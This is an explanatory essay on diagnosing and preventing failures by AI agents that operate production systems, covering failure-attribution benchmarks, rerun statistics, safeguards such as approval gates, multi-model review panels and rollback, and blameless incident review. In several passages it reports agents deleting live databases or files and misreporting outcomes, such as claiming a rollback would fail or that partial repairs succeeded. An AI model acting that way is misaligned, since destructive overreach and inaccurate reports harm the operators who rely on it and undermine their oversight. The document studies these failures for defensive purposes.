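Asking the agent why it acted is the easiest way to fill a gap in the records, but its answer is weak evidence. When Jer Crane asked after the PocketOS deletion, the agent replied that it had guessed. A language model doesn't keep a separate record of how it reached a decision. When someone asks for its reasons, it generates a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, which by then may include the news that the database is gone. A different model that had no part in the deletion could produce an equally convincing explanation from the same conversation. The Replit agent got even a simpler question wrong than why it had deleted the data, claiming that a rollback wouldn't work when it would.

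Reasoning the model writes before it acts is better evidence, since the outcome can't have influenced it. It sometimes mentions the document that led to a decision, but it can leave out something else that affected the choice.

A reviewer can treat the agent's explanation as a hypothesis to test. If the agent says it restarted a service because it assumed the load was low, the reviewer can check whether the trace contains a load figure, then rerun the agent with the same context plus the true figure. If the agent still restarts the service, the assumption probably wasn't the whole reason.

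### Rerunning a failed run

That test is a small counterfactual rerun. In a full rerun, the reviewer restores the state just before a suspect step, corrects the step and lets the agent continue. If the run now succeeds, the step looks decisive.

One successful rerun doesn't show that a step was decisive, because a model's output can vary even when its input doesn't. Suppose the corrected step leads to success in 6 of 10 reruns and the original step in 2 of 10. The observed success rate triples, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.17. A gap at least this large would therefore appear about one time in six even if the correction made no difference. With the same proportions in 20 reruns each (12 against 4), the p-value falls to about 0.02. Testing many steps also raises the risk of a false result. A reviewer who tries 30 harmless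 steps at the usual threshold of 0.05 could easily find one that looks decisive by luck.

The two successes with the original step also show that a step can be more or less decisive. This one made failure likely, but the agent sometimes recovered from it.

*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that correcting one step in a rerun often alters later prompts, tool results and the coordination between agents, so different reruns may implicate different steps.

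For an outage, the bigger obstacle is that the live system has changed. The connection pool is no longer 87% full, and nobody will restart the ordering service ten times as an experiment while customers are using it. A test copy can reproduce the agent's inputs, but it can't reproduce the outage without the same load and retries. The reviewer may therefore be able to show that the agent would have acted differently with the right figure, but not that this would have prevented the outage.

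### The first benchmark

Researchers call the search for the decisive error "failure attribution." *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that it is harder than debugging a conventional program because an agent can fail silently, while a conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure. In most methods, a judge, usually a language model, reads the trace and chooses a step as the decisive error without rerunning anything.

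*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several agents take turns working on a question. Three experts read the logs and marked the decisive error in each failure and the agent that made it. This took them about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

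The researchers then had GPT-4o search the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step and stopping at the first mistake, or repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading everything at once was best for finding the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but its accuracy was only 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest logs, which had 93–130 steps, accuracy in finding the decisive step fell to nearly zero.

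The judge was more reliable on totals. In the logs of one system with four main agents, all three methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company with hundreds of failures might therefore use the totals to learn which component to fix first, even if it couldn't trust the verdict on any single failure, but they are little help to a team reviewing one outage.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

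Several steps in a failed run can pass the counterfactual test, and Who&When labels the earliest one as the decisive error. *DeFA* (2026), a later attribution method, gives an example from the benchmark. At step 12 one agent retrieves a table of film rankings, at step 16 another agent uses it to compare two rankings, and step 19 outputs the resulting count. The benchmark labels step 16. Correcting the count at step 19 would also have produced the right answer, but that step only passed on an earlier mistake.

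Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, define the decisive error differently for their benchmark, TraceElephant. They choose the earliest point at which failure became inevitable, taking the agents' roles into account. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent responsible for checking facts misses it, they attribute the failure to the second agent, because the system could still have recovered until that check.

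The two definitions can lead to different verdicts on the same outage. Suppose the ticket shop's agent reads an outdated connection figure at 3:45, a risk check that should refresh the figure passes the old one at 3:46, and the agent restarts the service at 3:47. The earliest correctable step is the agent's reading at 3:45, while the earliest step that made failure inevitable is the risk check at 3:46. If an engineer then had to verify and approve the restart, the decisive step under the second definition would be the engineer's approval, even though the engineer may have seen only the agent's summary. Using the second definition therefore tends to put the blame on the last safeguard, and a reviewer could unintentionally put a person in the moral crumple zone.

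The second definition also depends on who was supposed to check what, so it includes a judgment about duty as well as cause. Teams will probably learn more from the first definition when improving their agent and from the second when improving their checks.

People don't fully agree even when they share a definition. TraceElephant's annotators first worked independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Kim and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that many failures have several plausible attributions, and that models scored poorly in earlier work largely because the benchmarks accepted only one. If so, some of GPT-4o's "wrong" answers on Who&When may have been defensible.

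### Fuller traces and newer methods

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from these logs. TraceElephant's 220 failures therefore include every agent's full input, the tools' raw output and the system's configuration. Among the methods that didn't rerun the system, the best was an agent that looked up parts of the trace as it needed them. It found the right step in 30% of cases with the full trace, 19% without the inputs, and 17% without the inputs or the configuration.

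TraceElephant also supplies working copies of the systems, so a judge can check a suspected error by rerunning them. This raised accuracy in identifying the decisive step to 33%, which is only six more correct answers across 220 failures. Those systems answered questions or fixed code, and reviewers can restore such tasks much more easily than a busy production service.

Other methods change how the judge works. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trace how errors spread from step to step, then ask a model whether fixing each suspected error would have made the run succeed. The method beat the previous best results on the two parts of Who&When by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised model on labelled failures, and it did far better than a general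 model on their test set, TracerTraj.

| Test and method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results with GPT-4o | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full traces | 66% | 30% |
| TraceElephant, full traces and reruns | 67% | 33% |
| TracerTraj, DeepSeek-V4-Pro without special training | 54.3% | 32.7% |
| TracerTraj, ASCon | 81.0% | 63.3% |

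The tests contain different failures, so only rows from the same test are comparable. ASCon's lead on TracerTraj is large, but a model trained on labelled failures can also learn quirks in how researchers made those failures.

### Clues left by injected errors

Researchers can label the decisive error without relying on experts' opinions if they insert it themselves, because they know which step they changed. *ReCast* (2026) describes how this method produced the 12,326 failures in Who&When Pro. Researchers inserted one error into a successful run and kept only the cases where the run then failed.

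Inserting an error can leave other traces, though. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text-based game. The agent normally writes down its reasoning, but that text is missing after the inserted error. Choosing the last step that has any reasoning, without reading it, finds the error in 310 of the 311 runs, while GPT-4.1 found it in 58.8%.

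Small models trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao filled in ordinary reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while GPT-4.1's fell by 4 and Claude Sonnet 5's by 9. The trained models had learned to detect where the text stopped, which would be useless in a real incident.

A second benchmark, AFTraj, mixes inserted errors with natural ones that agents made on their own. GPT-4.1 and a simple classifier that looks only at the words in one step at a time each identified the decisive error in 82 of the benchmark's 163 failures. But the classifier found 65.7% of the inserted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Errors in real outages are natural, so this result favours GPT-4.1. The evidence is limited, because the benchmark has only 55 natural failures and most of them come from a kind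 of task that differs from most of the inserted ones. When Xu and Gao compared only failures from that kind of task, the gap between the classifier's scores on inserted and natural errors shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and the remaining gap could have been due to chance.

The scoring rule can also hide poor judgment. A third benchmark, Aegis, tests whether a judge can identify which agents in a conversation were at fault. Under a rule that gives partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2%, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only the exact set of agents at fault counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%. A reviewer may sometimes have to hold all the agents jointly responsible, as when causation is diffuse, but a judge that always did so would not help anyone find what to fix.

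### Faults outside the agent's steps

These benchmarks all assume that the fault lies in something an agent did. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) builds that assumption into its data by taking 100 failed runs, removing 12 in which the agent's behaviour wasn't the cause, and labelling steps in the other 88. This filter makes sense for a study of agents' mistakes, but in an outage it could remove the cases where the infrastructure or the inputs were at fault, which is often what the teams are arguing about. A judge that has to choose a step can't name the unlimited retries as the cause.

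Zhao, Misra and Pandey (2026), in *TRACE*, look for the fault in the documents and instructions that the agent relied on. They work at Amazon and tested their system on 60 synthetic conversations, each with a known flaw in one of the agent's sources. In one type, a written procedure still had an approval limit of $50,000 after the limit had changed to $25,000. The system starts from the user's complaint and works backwards through the trace to the earliest point that conflicts with it. It found the right point in 72.7% of conversations. (That isn't a whole number out of 60, so the figure may be an average or leave some conversations out.)

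A second agent then opens the sources to find out whether the information was outdated or missing. For flaws in the knowledge base, it chose correctly 83% of the time when it read the sources and 33% when it didn't, because outdated and missing information look the same in the conversation. This supports keeping old versions of documents, since a reviewer who opens a page that was corrected after the outage will find nothing wrong. *TRACE* also relies on a user to supply the right answer, and after an outage there may be nobody who can.

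In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) inject faults into the agent's environment. Their benchmark, AgentChaosBench, runs five applications, such as one that turns questions into database queries, and introduces ten kinds of fault between the agents and the tools and services they use. Each faulty run is paired with a fault-free run that uses the same model and task. A judge receives the trace of the faulty run, with every sign of the injection removed, and has to name the type of fault and the component it affected.

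The best judge, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the right type of fault in 24.8% of the 250 faulty runs, compared with 9% for random guessing. It found the right component in 31% of the runs that had one to find, and got both right in 22%. Its success depended heavily on whether the fault left an obvious error in the trace. This table shows, for seven of the ten faults, how many runs had the right fault among the judge's top three guesses.

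| Injected fault | Runs out of 25 |
|---|---|
| A tool returned an error | 24 |
| A request to another agent timed out | 23 |
| A tool took 15 seconds longer than it should have | 11 |
| A task went to the wrong agent | 10 |
| A tool returned altered content | 4 |
| An agent repeated the same tool call | 2 |
| A safety check let a forbidden request through | 1 |

Altered content is the closest of these to an outdated dependency graph or wiki page. The tool responds normally, and nothing in the trace marks the content as wrong. When smaller judges had the matching faultless run for comparison, they got much better at spotting delays and oversized responses but slightly worse at spotting altered content. A reviewer is unlikely to have a matching run after a real outage.

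The judges missed even the easier faults surprisingly often. A short program could count repeated calls or flag a 15-second delay, but Zhang, Li and colleagues leave that for future work. They tested only one large model and four small ones, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do better. The benchmark measures whether a judge can recognise the fault, not whether that fault made the run fail.

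Two results apply to reviews of any kind. When the researchers ran DeepSeek-v4-pro again on the same traces, 48% of its first choices changed, although its overall accuracy barely moved. A reviewer who asks a model only once for the cause may therefore get a confident answer that a second attempt would contradict. The full traces had a median length of about 108,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A version with one line per operation cost about an eighth as much to analyse, and DeepSeek-v4-pro did no worse with it. A company should still keep the full inputs, given what TraceElephant found, but a judge may not need to read all of them at once.

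### Diagnosing the infrastructure itself

Models can also help people diagnose a live service, though the benchmarks of repair agents gave mixed results. *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) describes Alex Palcuie's year of trying this on real incidents as an engineer on Anthropic's reliability team.

Claude has repeatedly misdiagnosed one type of incident. The servers that run the model keep intermediate results in a cache so that they don't have to process the whole prompt again for every new word. When a fault wipes the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts at once. On the graphs, the number of requests roughly doubles just as the errors begin. Each time Palcuie showed Claude such a graph, it concluded that demand had grown and the service needed more servers, when the actual problem was the lost cache.

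Palcuie corrected this mistake six or seven times. Adding a note to Claude's standing instructions helped with this type of incident, but Claude still confused correlation with cause in other incidents. Palcuie worries that new engineers will believe the wrong diagnosis. An agent could easily make the same mistake in a retry storm by treating retries as requests from new customers.

Claude was much better at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve 2025, Palcuie asked it about a rise in server errors. It traced them to an image-processing bug that occurred when a request contained exactly 22 images, then found that about 200 accounts were sending such requests. Those accounts belonged to a group of roughly 4,000 that someone had created at a steady rate, most of them still unused. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug without calling in the abuse team.

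Claude has the same strengths and weaknesses when it drafts incident reviews. It assembles timelines well from chat messages and meeting transcripts, but Palcuie finds that it jumps to a single root cause. It also lacks history that nobody wrote down, such as why the team never tested a backup database.

Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives an example of a more useful diagnosis. About 44 tests of a new service had stopped running, and Claude found that they had disappeared when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch for part of the software, that morning. This is also just a correlation, but an engineer can check it by turning the flag off. Palcuie similarly recommends rolling back a suspect recent release, if that is easy to do, and seeing whether the errors fall. A fall is better evidence than the graphs alone, but even if the errors continue, the release may still have triggered a metastable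 failure.

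## Safeguards from reliability engineering and how far they have been tested

Rolling back a release helps once customers are seeing errors. Other safeguards act earlier, by checking a change, limiting its scope or slowing it down. Many predate AI agents, and there is much less evidence about how well they control agents. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research, finds that the evidence for ways to make agent applications reliable comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

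### Checking the state before a change

Before an agent restarts the ticket shop's ordering service, a person or program should check how many of the 100 shared connections are in use. The shop could instruct the agent to check, but agents often don't follow instructions. A separate program that reads the figure and blocks the restart above a set limit would be more reliable. Google has a similar safeguard. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent can't directly run the script that drains a cell. It has to send a request to a control program, which checks that there is enough spare capacity and applies the same rules to people.

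A plan should be checked against the live system as late as possible, because a reading can go out of date while the plan waits for approval. *ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a repair system for Kubernetes that checks each plan twice. It compares the plan with fixed rules on arrival, then checks the live system just before execution, including the resources available and the number of other repairs in progress.

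*OpenKedge* (He and Yu, 2026) lets agents propose changes but not make them directly. A program compares each proposal with current data on dependencies and traffic. In one simulation, an agent proposed shutting down a machine it thought was unused, although other services depended on it. In another, an agent proposed removing servers during peak traffic. The program blocked both changes. The paper uses scenarios that He and Yu wrote and doesn't report how many they ran or how often the program blocked a safe change, so the simulations show only that such a check can work.

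People also have to write OpenKedge's rules by hand, which He and Yu list as a limitation, so the rules can stop only dangers that somebody foresaw. One of their example rules prevents an agent with a low trust score from changing a record within an hour after its owner last edited it. A similar rule could help with the problem Vaccaro described, in which an agent can't tell another agent's deliberate change from a mistake.

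Google's risk check also considers the error budget. That is useful, but the budget measures failures that have already happened, so a service could have most of its budget left while 87 of its 100 connections are in use.

### Patil's resilience budget

Patil's proposal in VentureBeat tries to measure how much more stress a system can take before it misses its service level objectives. Patil calls this amount the resilience budget and would recompute it continuously from four signals:

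- The burn rate is the speed at which the service is using up its error budget. At five times the expected rate, a month's budget lasts six days, and Patil would treat the resilience budget as almost empty.
- The latency trend shows whether the slowest 1% of requests are getting slower, even if they are still within the target.
- Dependency saturation shows how full shared resources are, such as the connection pool.
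- Application behaviour includes the share of customers who complete a session, which can fall before the infrastructure metrics change.

Every agent action and chaos experiment uses some of the budget, and a shared ledger records how much. Suppose 80 of the ticket shop's connections are in use. An agent's restart would need another 12, and so would another team's chaos experiment. Either would fit alone, but both would bring the total to 104. With the ledger, whichever came second would have to wait. If the budget falls below a set floor, the agent has to wait or call a person. Patil would also have people decide when the signals are ambiguous.

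Patil developed the model through research with engineers at organisations including Intuit and GPTZero, but reports no test of it, and nobody else appears to have published one. The article's text doesn't explain how to combine the four signals or estimate what an action will use. That estimate could be difficult because small differences can matter. In Huang and colleagues' database experiment, the system recovered from one period of reduced capacity, but a period one second longer caused a lasting failure. A company would therefore need a large safety margin, which would also block many harmless repairs.

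The budget will also be lowest when the system is in trouble, so a strict floor would keep a remediation agent from acting during many of the incidents it was built for. Exempting actions that reduce load, such as limiting retries, would make sense because engineers ended most of the metastable failures in Huang and colleagues' survey by cutting load.

### Limiting what an agent can change

A check on load doesn't help if the agent has misunderstood which system the user meant. Narrow credentials can limit the damage. OpenKedge, for example, issues a temporary credential for one action on one resource when it approves a proposal. If the token at PocketOS had worked this way, it would probably have expired long before the agent found it. But a narrow credential can still be issued for the wrong target. If an agent decides that "the old branch" means payments-2024 and the rules allow the deletion,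 the credential will let the agent delete payments-2024.

Some jobs don't require an agent to change the live system. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team behind Amazon's Kiro. It has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. When an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in less than 14 minutes, and the engineer on call then decided what to do. In another case, the agent traced 96.5% of a model's errors to two groups of servers, which led to the discovery of a hidden bug in another service.

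This arrangement is much safer than the one in December 2025, when an engineer's broad permissions let Kiro delete a live environment. The added safety comes from the read-only accounts rather than the 96.9% figure, which counts calls regardless of their consequences. A single call was enough to delete PocketOS's database. Somarouthu's description also comes from inside the company that sells Kiro.

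*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar separation into the agent itself. One part plans, another can only read, and a third makes changes from an approved list. The system solved 66.3% of 86 benchmark tasks in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. Separating reading from writing therefore doesn't have to make an agent less capable. The result provides little evidence about safety, because a task counts as solved even if the other four attempts failed, and those attempts could do damage on a live system.

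Deletion protection gives people time to notice a mistake. With the 48-hour delay that Railway has since added, Crane could have cancelled the deletion at PocketOS. A preview, or dry run, lists what a command would change without running it. Google requires one from every system that agents use. Slides from a 2025 USENIX reliability conference call for a preview, a stated reason, a ticket and a person's confirmation before any change. A preview at DataTalks.Club would have listed the production database, and Grigorev might have noticed it. But a preview of a restart would look the same whether 40 or 87 connections were in use, so it doesn't replace a check on load.

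#### ARBITER's four actions

A company can also restrict an agent to a short list of actions. ARBITER allows four: adding one copy of a service, giving a service slightly more processor time, evicting one copy from its machine, and returning to an earlier software version. It rejects any other action, whether a language model or a conventional program proposes it.

Habibi and Leon-Garcia tested this on a four-machine cluster running a demonstration social network. In ten runs, they released a faulty version of one service. ARBITER's conventional planner restored the old version every time, in about 80 seconds on average. Kubernetes' standard autoscaler either added more copies of the faulty version or did nothing. In a different test, Claude Sonnet picked the right service to repair in all five runs, although a fixed rule would have stopped it from adding capacity anywhere else. ARBITER also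 rejected all 11 deliberately invalid proposals.

Five runs are very few, since a planner that was right only 55% of the time would still get all five right about one time in 20. The test program also approved every plan that passed the rules, so the experiment didn't test human approval.

ARBITER waits until a spare copy of the service is ready before it evicts one from an overloaded machine, and it did this successfully in all five runs of another test. But the service handled 561 requests a second, compared with 620 when the standard autoscaler worked alone. The difference could be chance, but there is no sign that these repairs helped customers.

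### Slowing and reversing a change

Some effects of a change are impossible to predict, but a company can limit the damage they do before anyone notices them. In a staged rollout, an engineer or agent changes one instance of a service, watches it, and then changes the next. In the larger ticket shop example, restarting the three slow instances one at a time would have avoided the overload, because the nine still running can serve 900 requests a second and customers send only 800. Each stage also needs a check that the system has recovered. The engineers in the 2017 Cassandra case restarted their servers one after another and still caused an overload.

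Google also gives agents authority in stages. An agent starts by investigating, then acts with a person's approval. It acts alone only in well-defined situations, after it has shown high precision in tests. In these tests, an agent that recommends only "rollback" gets no credit if the right repair is to roll back a specific version of a specific program.

A rate limit restricts how many changes an agent can make in a given time, and a circuit breaker stops the agent after too many failures. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require both. Microsoft's *Agent Reliability Engineering*, a tutorial for a software package, covers circuit breakers. In *SREGym*, a circuit breaker that stopped Stratus after two attempts would have prevented some risky changes, but probably also some successful repairs.

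#### Undoing a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe how that agent can reverse a repair that makes things worse. It measures the severity of a failure as

*w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*

where *A* is the number of alerts, *V* the number of violated service agreements and *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* are positive. The agent records the state of the system, runs up to 20 commands and measures the severity again. If it has risen, a second agent undoes the commands, starting with the last. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical repairs:

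| Repair | Severity before | Highest severity during the repair | Severity after the last command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move work off a machine | 12 | 18 | 9 | Keep |
| Upgrade a service | 15 | 22 | 11 | Keep |
| Install a faulty version | 15 | 30 | 30 | Undo, back to 15 |

The paper proves that severity after each completed repair, including any undo, is never higher than at the start. The guarantee doesn't apply while a repair is under way, so customers would still experience the severity of 30. The proof assumes that every undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time.

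Those assumptions are least realistic in the outages Patil describes. The agent can restore a configuration file, but it can't undo a restart that has already dropped customers' connections. Restoring the settings wouldn't end a metastable failure either. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect undo is difficult in practice, for example when a change has affected outside systems.

The severity measure can also miss serious harm. Deleting a database's only restore points might not trigger an alert, so the agent would keep the change. To guard against this, STRATUS rejects commands it can't undo and moves files to a backup volume instead of deleting them.

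On two benchmarks, STRATUS's success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. This supports the idea that an agent fixes more problems when it can undo a bad attempt and try again. But the success rate doesn't measure the harm the bad attempts did.

An agent that has lost track of what happened may not be able to repair its own damage. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI agent to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as if it had succeeded. Moving the files to the nonexistent folder destroyed them one by one, and the agent couldn't recover them. Vanlightly recommends recovery methods that don't depend on the agent, such as keeping old versions of data and making backups read-only.

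### Approval by people and by other models

Human approval is the usual safeguard for changes that nobody can undo, but Anthropic has reported that users of its coding agent approve 93% of permission prompts. Users may not be reading the prompts, or most prompts may simply be harmless. If 20 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous and users reject 70, those 70 could include all of the dangerous ones or none. In the paper on Semantic Quorum Assurance, He and Yu argue that people who review dozens of harmless requests an hour become careless. This is plausible, but they didn't measure it.

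He and Yu instead have several models review each proposal. A panel of two, four or seven models votes, depending on the risk. The models come from different families and have different roles, such as database administrator or security auditor, and some can veto a change. He and Yu generated 500 scenarios from templates, checked the labels themselves, and ran each test scenario five times.

| Reviewer | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
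|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent that proposed the change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel using different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The panel of different models did far better than the others. Adding reviewers didn't help when they all used the same model, presumably because they tended to make the same mistakes. When He and Yu simulated a diverse panel whose members always failed together, it approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

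However, these results exclude 40 ambiguous scenarios, most of which lack the data needed to judge the change. These are the closest the test comes to incomplete context. In the other scenarios, the system's state and the evidence were enough to judge the change, so the results measure whether models notice a danger when they have enough information to detect it.

Almost a third of the changes in the test were unsafe, which is probably far more than in normal operations. If 10 of 10,000 proposed changes were unsafe, a panel with the same error rates would catch nearly all 10 but also reject about 310 safe ones. If people had to review every rejection, they would see about 31 false alarms for each unsafe change and might start approving the rejected changes out of habit.

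### Agents as first responders

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies should let agents respond to alerts first. Tane says companies set alerts to go off rarely to avoid waking engineers. Agents could look into thousands of weaker signals, such as a small rise in response times, and find problems earlier. They would fix what they could and call a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected. Tane is building a company on this idea.

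Parts of it are already in use at Anthropic, where Claude monitors alerts and follows written criteria to decide whether to call an engineer or wait until morning. Tane suggests that companies first give an agent read-only access and send it their noisiest alert. For two weeks, engineers would count how often they found something the agent had missed. This is a sensible test of diagnosis, but it wouldn't show whether the agent's repairs are safe.

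Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to handle many incidents successfully, but sees a danger in incidents that are too complicated for them. Tane assumes that the agent will call a person in those cases, while Hochstein worries that it will first try several repairs and make things worse. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, possibly while the agents were still making changes.

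This is a prediction, and Hochstein doesn't cite an outage that happened this way. But the experiments support one part of it, because agents often don't detect that they have failed and so have no reason to call anyone. In *Incident-Arena*, for example, agents that had completed only part of a repair usually reported success.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate the easy parts of a job and leave people the parts they couldn't automate. People then get less practice but still have to take over in the most difficult situations. If an agent handles 95 of the ticket shop's 100 incidents a year, the engineers will handle only five, probably the strangest ones. They may also know less about the system's current state when they start on an incident.

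Papapanagiotou and colleagues, by contrast, consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the size of the system, and want engineers to design safeguards for agents instead. That may be right for routine repairs, but whoever takes over from a failed agent still has to know how to run the service without it. Practice on simulated incidents can help, but Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault they haven't foreseen.

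Tane and Hochstein could both be right if agents shorten most outages and make a few much worse. A company can reduce the risk of making an outage worse by allowing the agent only one repair attempt. If the service doesn't recover, the agent would lose its write access and call an engineer with a list of its changes. The agent would then at least not be changing the system while the engineer works on it.

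### Chaos experiments that include the agent

Patil argues that an agent's actions can disturb a system just as a failed server does, so chaos experiments should include them. At the ticket shop, engineers could fill 87 of the 100 connections in a test copy's pool, start a background index rebuild, and alert the agent to a slow service to see whether it checks the pool before restarting anything. They could then restart the service themselves under the same conditions to see whether it survives. These separate tests could reveal a weakness in the agent or the infrastructure before it causes an outage, and could reduce disputes if an outage still occurred.

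Engineers can also test an agent by deliberately giving it bad information. *Chaos Engineering Has a Blind Spot. Agentic AI Lives in It* (Patil, 2026) suggests replacing the data an AI system searches with a copy that is 14 days old, or adding a document that is factually wrong. These tests are mainly for systems that answer questions, but engineers could test a remediation agent the same way by giving it last month's dependency graph. *Why Agentic AI Demands Intent-Based Chaos Engineering* (Patil, 2026) proposes using the system's structure, sensitivity and service targets to calculate how much stress to apply. Patil holds a patent on this approach.

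Patil's system passes the test with outdated data if its score on 50 sampled prompts stays within 5% of normal. That sample is too small for such a narrow limit, because if the system normally answers 90% of prompts correctly, chance alone typically moves the score by about four percentage points.

Detecting rare mistakes takes even more trials. An agent that one time in 20 restarts a busy service without checking has a 36% chance of passing 20 trials in a row. It would take 59 trials to bring that chance below 5%.

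## Incident review without a single culprit

A chaos experiment can show in advance whether an agent or the infrastructure fails a given test. After a real outage, the people involved have to explain what happened, and they may have reasons to leave things out. Reliability engineers have tried to solve this by writing incident reviews that blame nobody.

### The blameless review

Google traces blameless review to health care and avionics, where mistakes can kill people. Reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and "did the right thing with the information they had." They then ask why that information was incomplete or wrong, which is also the main question about an agent that acted on incomplete context.

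John Allspaw gives the practical argument in *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, a Kitchen Soap post about reviews at the online marketplace. An engineer who expects punishment will leave out details. Managers then learn less about how people actually work, the hidden weakness remains, and someone else eventually runs into it. Etsy therefore lets engineers describe, without fear of punishment, what they did, saw, expected and assumed.

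The action must have made sense to the engineer at the time, or they wouldn't have taken it, so the reviewers want to know why it did. Allspaw borrows three possible answers from the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel: the person thought the accident was impossible, saw no connection between it and what they were doing, or considered the goal worth the risk. The first answer fits Grigorev, who approved "terraform destroy" thinking it would delete only duplicates.

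Google illustrates the difference with one of its own outages. Engineers were retiring a rack of servers when the automation failed partway through, so they ran it again. By then the list of machines to retire was empty, and a bug made the software treat an empty list as "no filter". Within minutes it erased the disks of every machine of that kind worldwide. Few users noticed, because other data centres took over the traffic, but reinstalling the machines took two days.

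Google compares a deliberately bad review of this outage with a good one. The bad review blames one engineer alone and proposes to "make humans less error-prone". The good one proposes, among other things, that no single operation should be able to affect servers of different classes. That fix would work equally well if an agent had rerun the job.

### Cook's argument against a root cause

Google's reviews still have a section for root causes and the trigger. The physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, calls naming a root cause "fundamentally wrong". Hospitals and power stations have many layers of defence that usually stop a single fault, so an accident needs several faults at once, each of them necessary. Most of these faults were already there while the system was working. Cook thinks people single out one fault because they need something specific to blame, and that hindsight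 makes the danger look more obvious than it was.

Allspaw applies this argument to websites in Kitchen Soap's *Each necessary, but only jointly sufficient*. He warns that the "Five Whys", in which reviewers repeatedly ask why something happened, tends to follow a single chain of events and miss causes that had to combine. In the comments, one reader argues that the crash of Air France flight 447 did have a root cause, because the pilots held the nose up in a stall when diving would have saved the plane. Allspaw replies that the pilots climbed for a reason, and that preventing similar accidents depends on finding it.

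Cook is more convincing about causes than about repairs. He argues that a system's weaknesses keep changing, which already makes an identical accident very unlikely. Blocking the last step therefore does little good, in his view, and adds complexity. But software can keep the same weakness for a long time and expose every customer to it. For example, two Railway customers lost production volumes through the same API operation. Railway then added a delay, which acts only on the last step but could save the next customer's data.

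### Leveson's control model and CAST

*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Nancy Leveson, 2026) treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which can be a person or a program, acts on a process and receives feedback about it. It chooses its actions using a process model, which is its beliefs about the current state of the process. Those beliefs can be wrong from the start, or become wrong because feedback is missing, incorrect or late. A controller can also make a bad decision when its beliefs are accurate.

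An agent gets much of its process model, its picture of the system it controls, from its context. The accident model therefore covers both an agent that restarts a service because its load figure is outdated and one that restarts the service despite having the correct figure.

Leveson's main example is an explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands in 2014. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance and added heat because they thought it was warming too slowly. Their instruments didn't show how fast the temperature was rising. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid they were heating, couldn't react with the catalyst. Earlier tests had shown this, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated them. An automatic protection system then closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, and this trapped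 the gas.

An investigator who stopped at the operators' mistakes would have missed the outdated test result. As with Amazon's outdated wiki page, people acted on information that was no longer true.

Leveson's method for reviewing accidents is called CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory. In outline, the reviewers:

1. define the system, the loss and the limits that should have held, such as "a restart must not remove more capacity than the service has to spare";
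2. write a timeline and list the questions it raises;
3. draw the control structure, which shows who or what controlled each part and what feedback came back;
4. ask what each controller was responsible for, what it did, what feedback it had, what it believed and why;
5. look for weaknesses that affected several controllers, such as time pressure, and recommend changes.

The control structure extends upwards to managers and regulators. At Moerdijk, for example, Leveson finds that inspectors mainly checked whether Shell had the right documents and overlooked behaviour they could have treated as violations.

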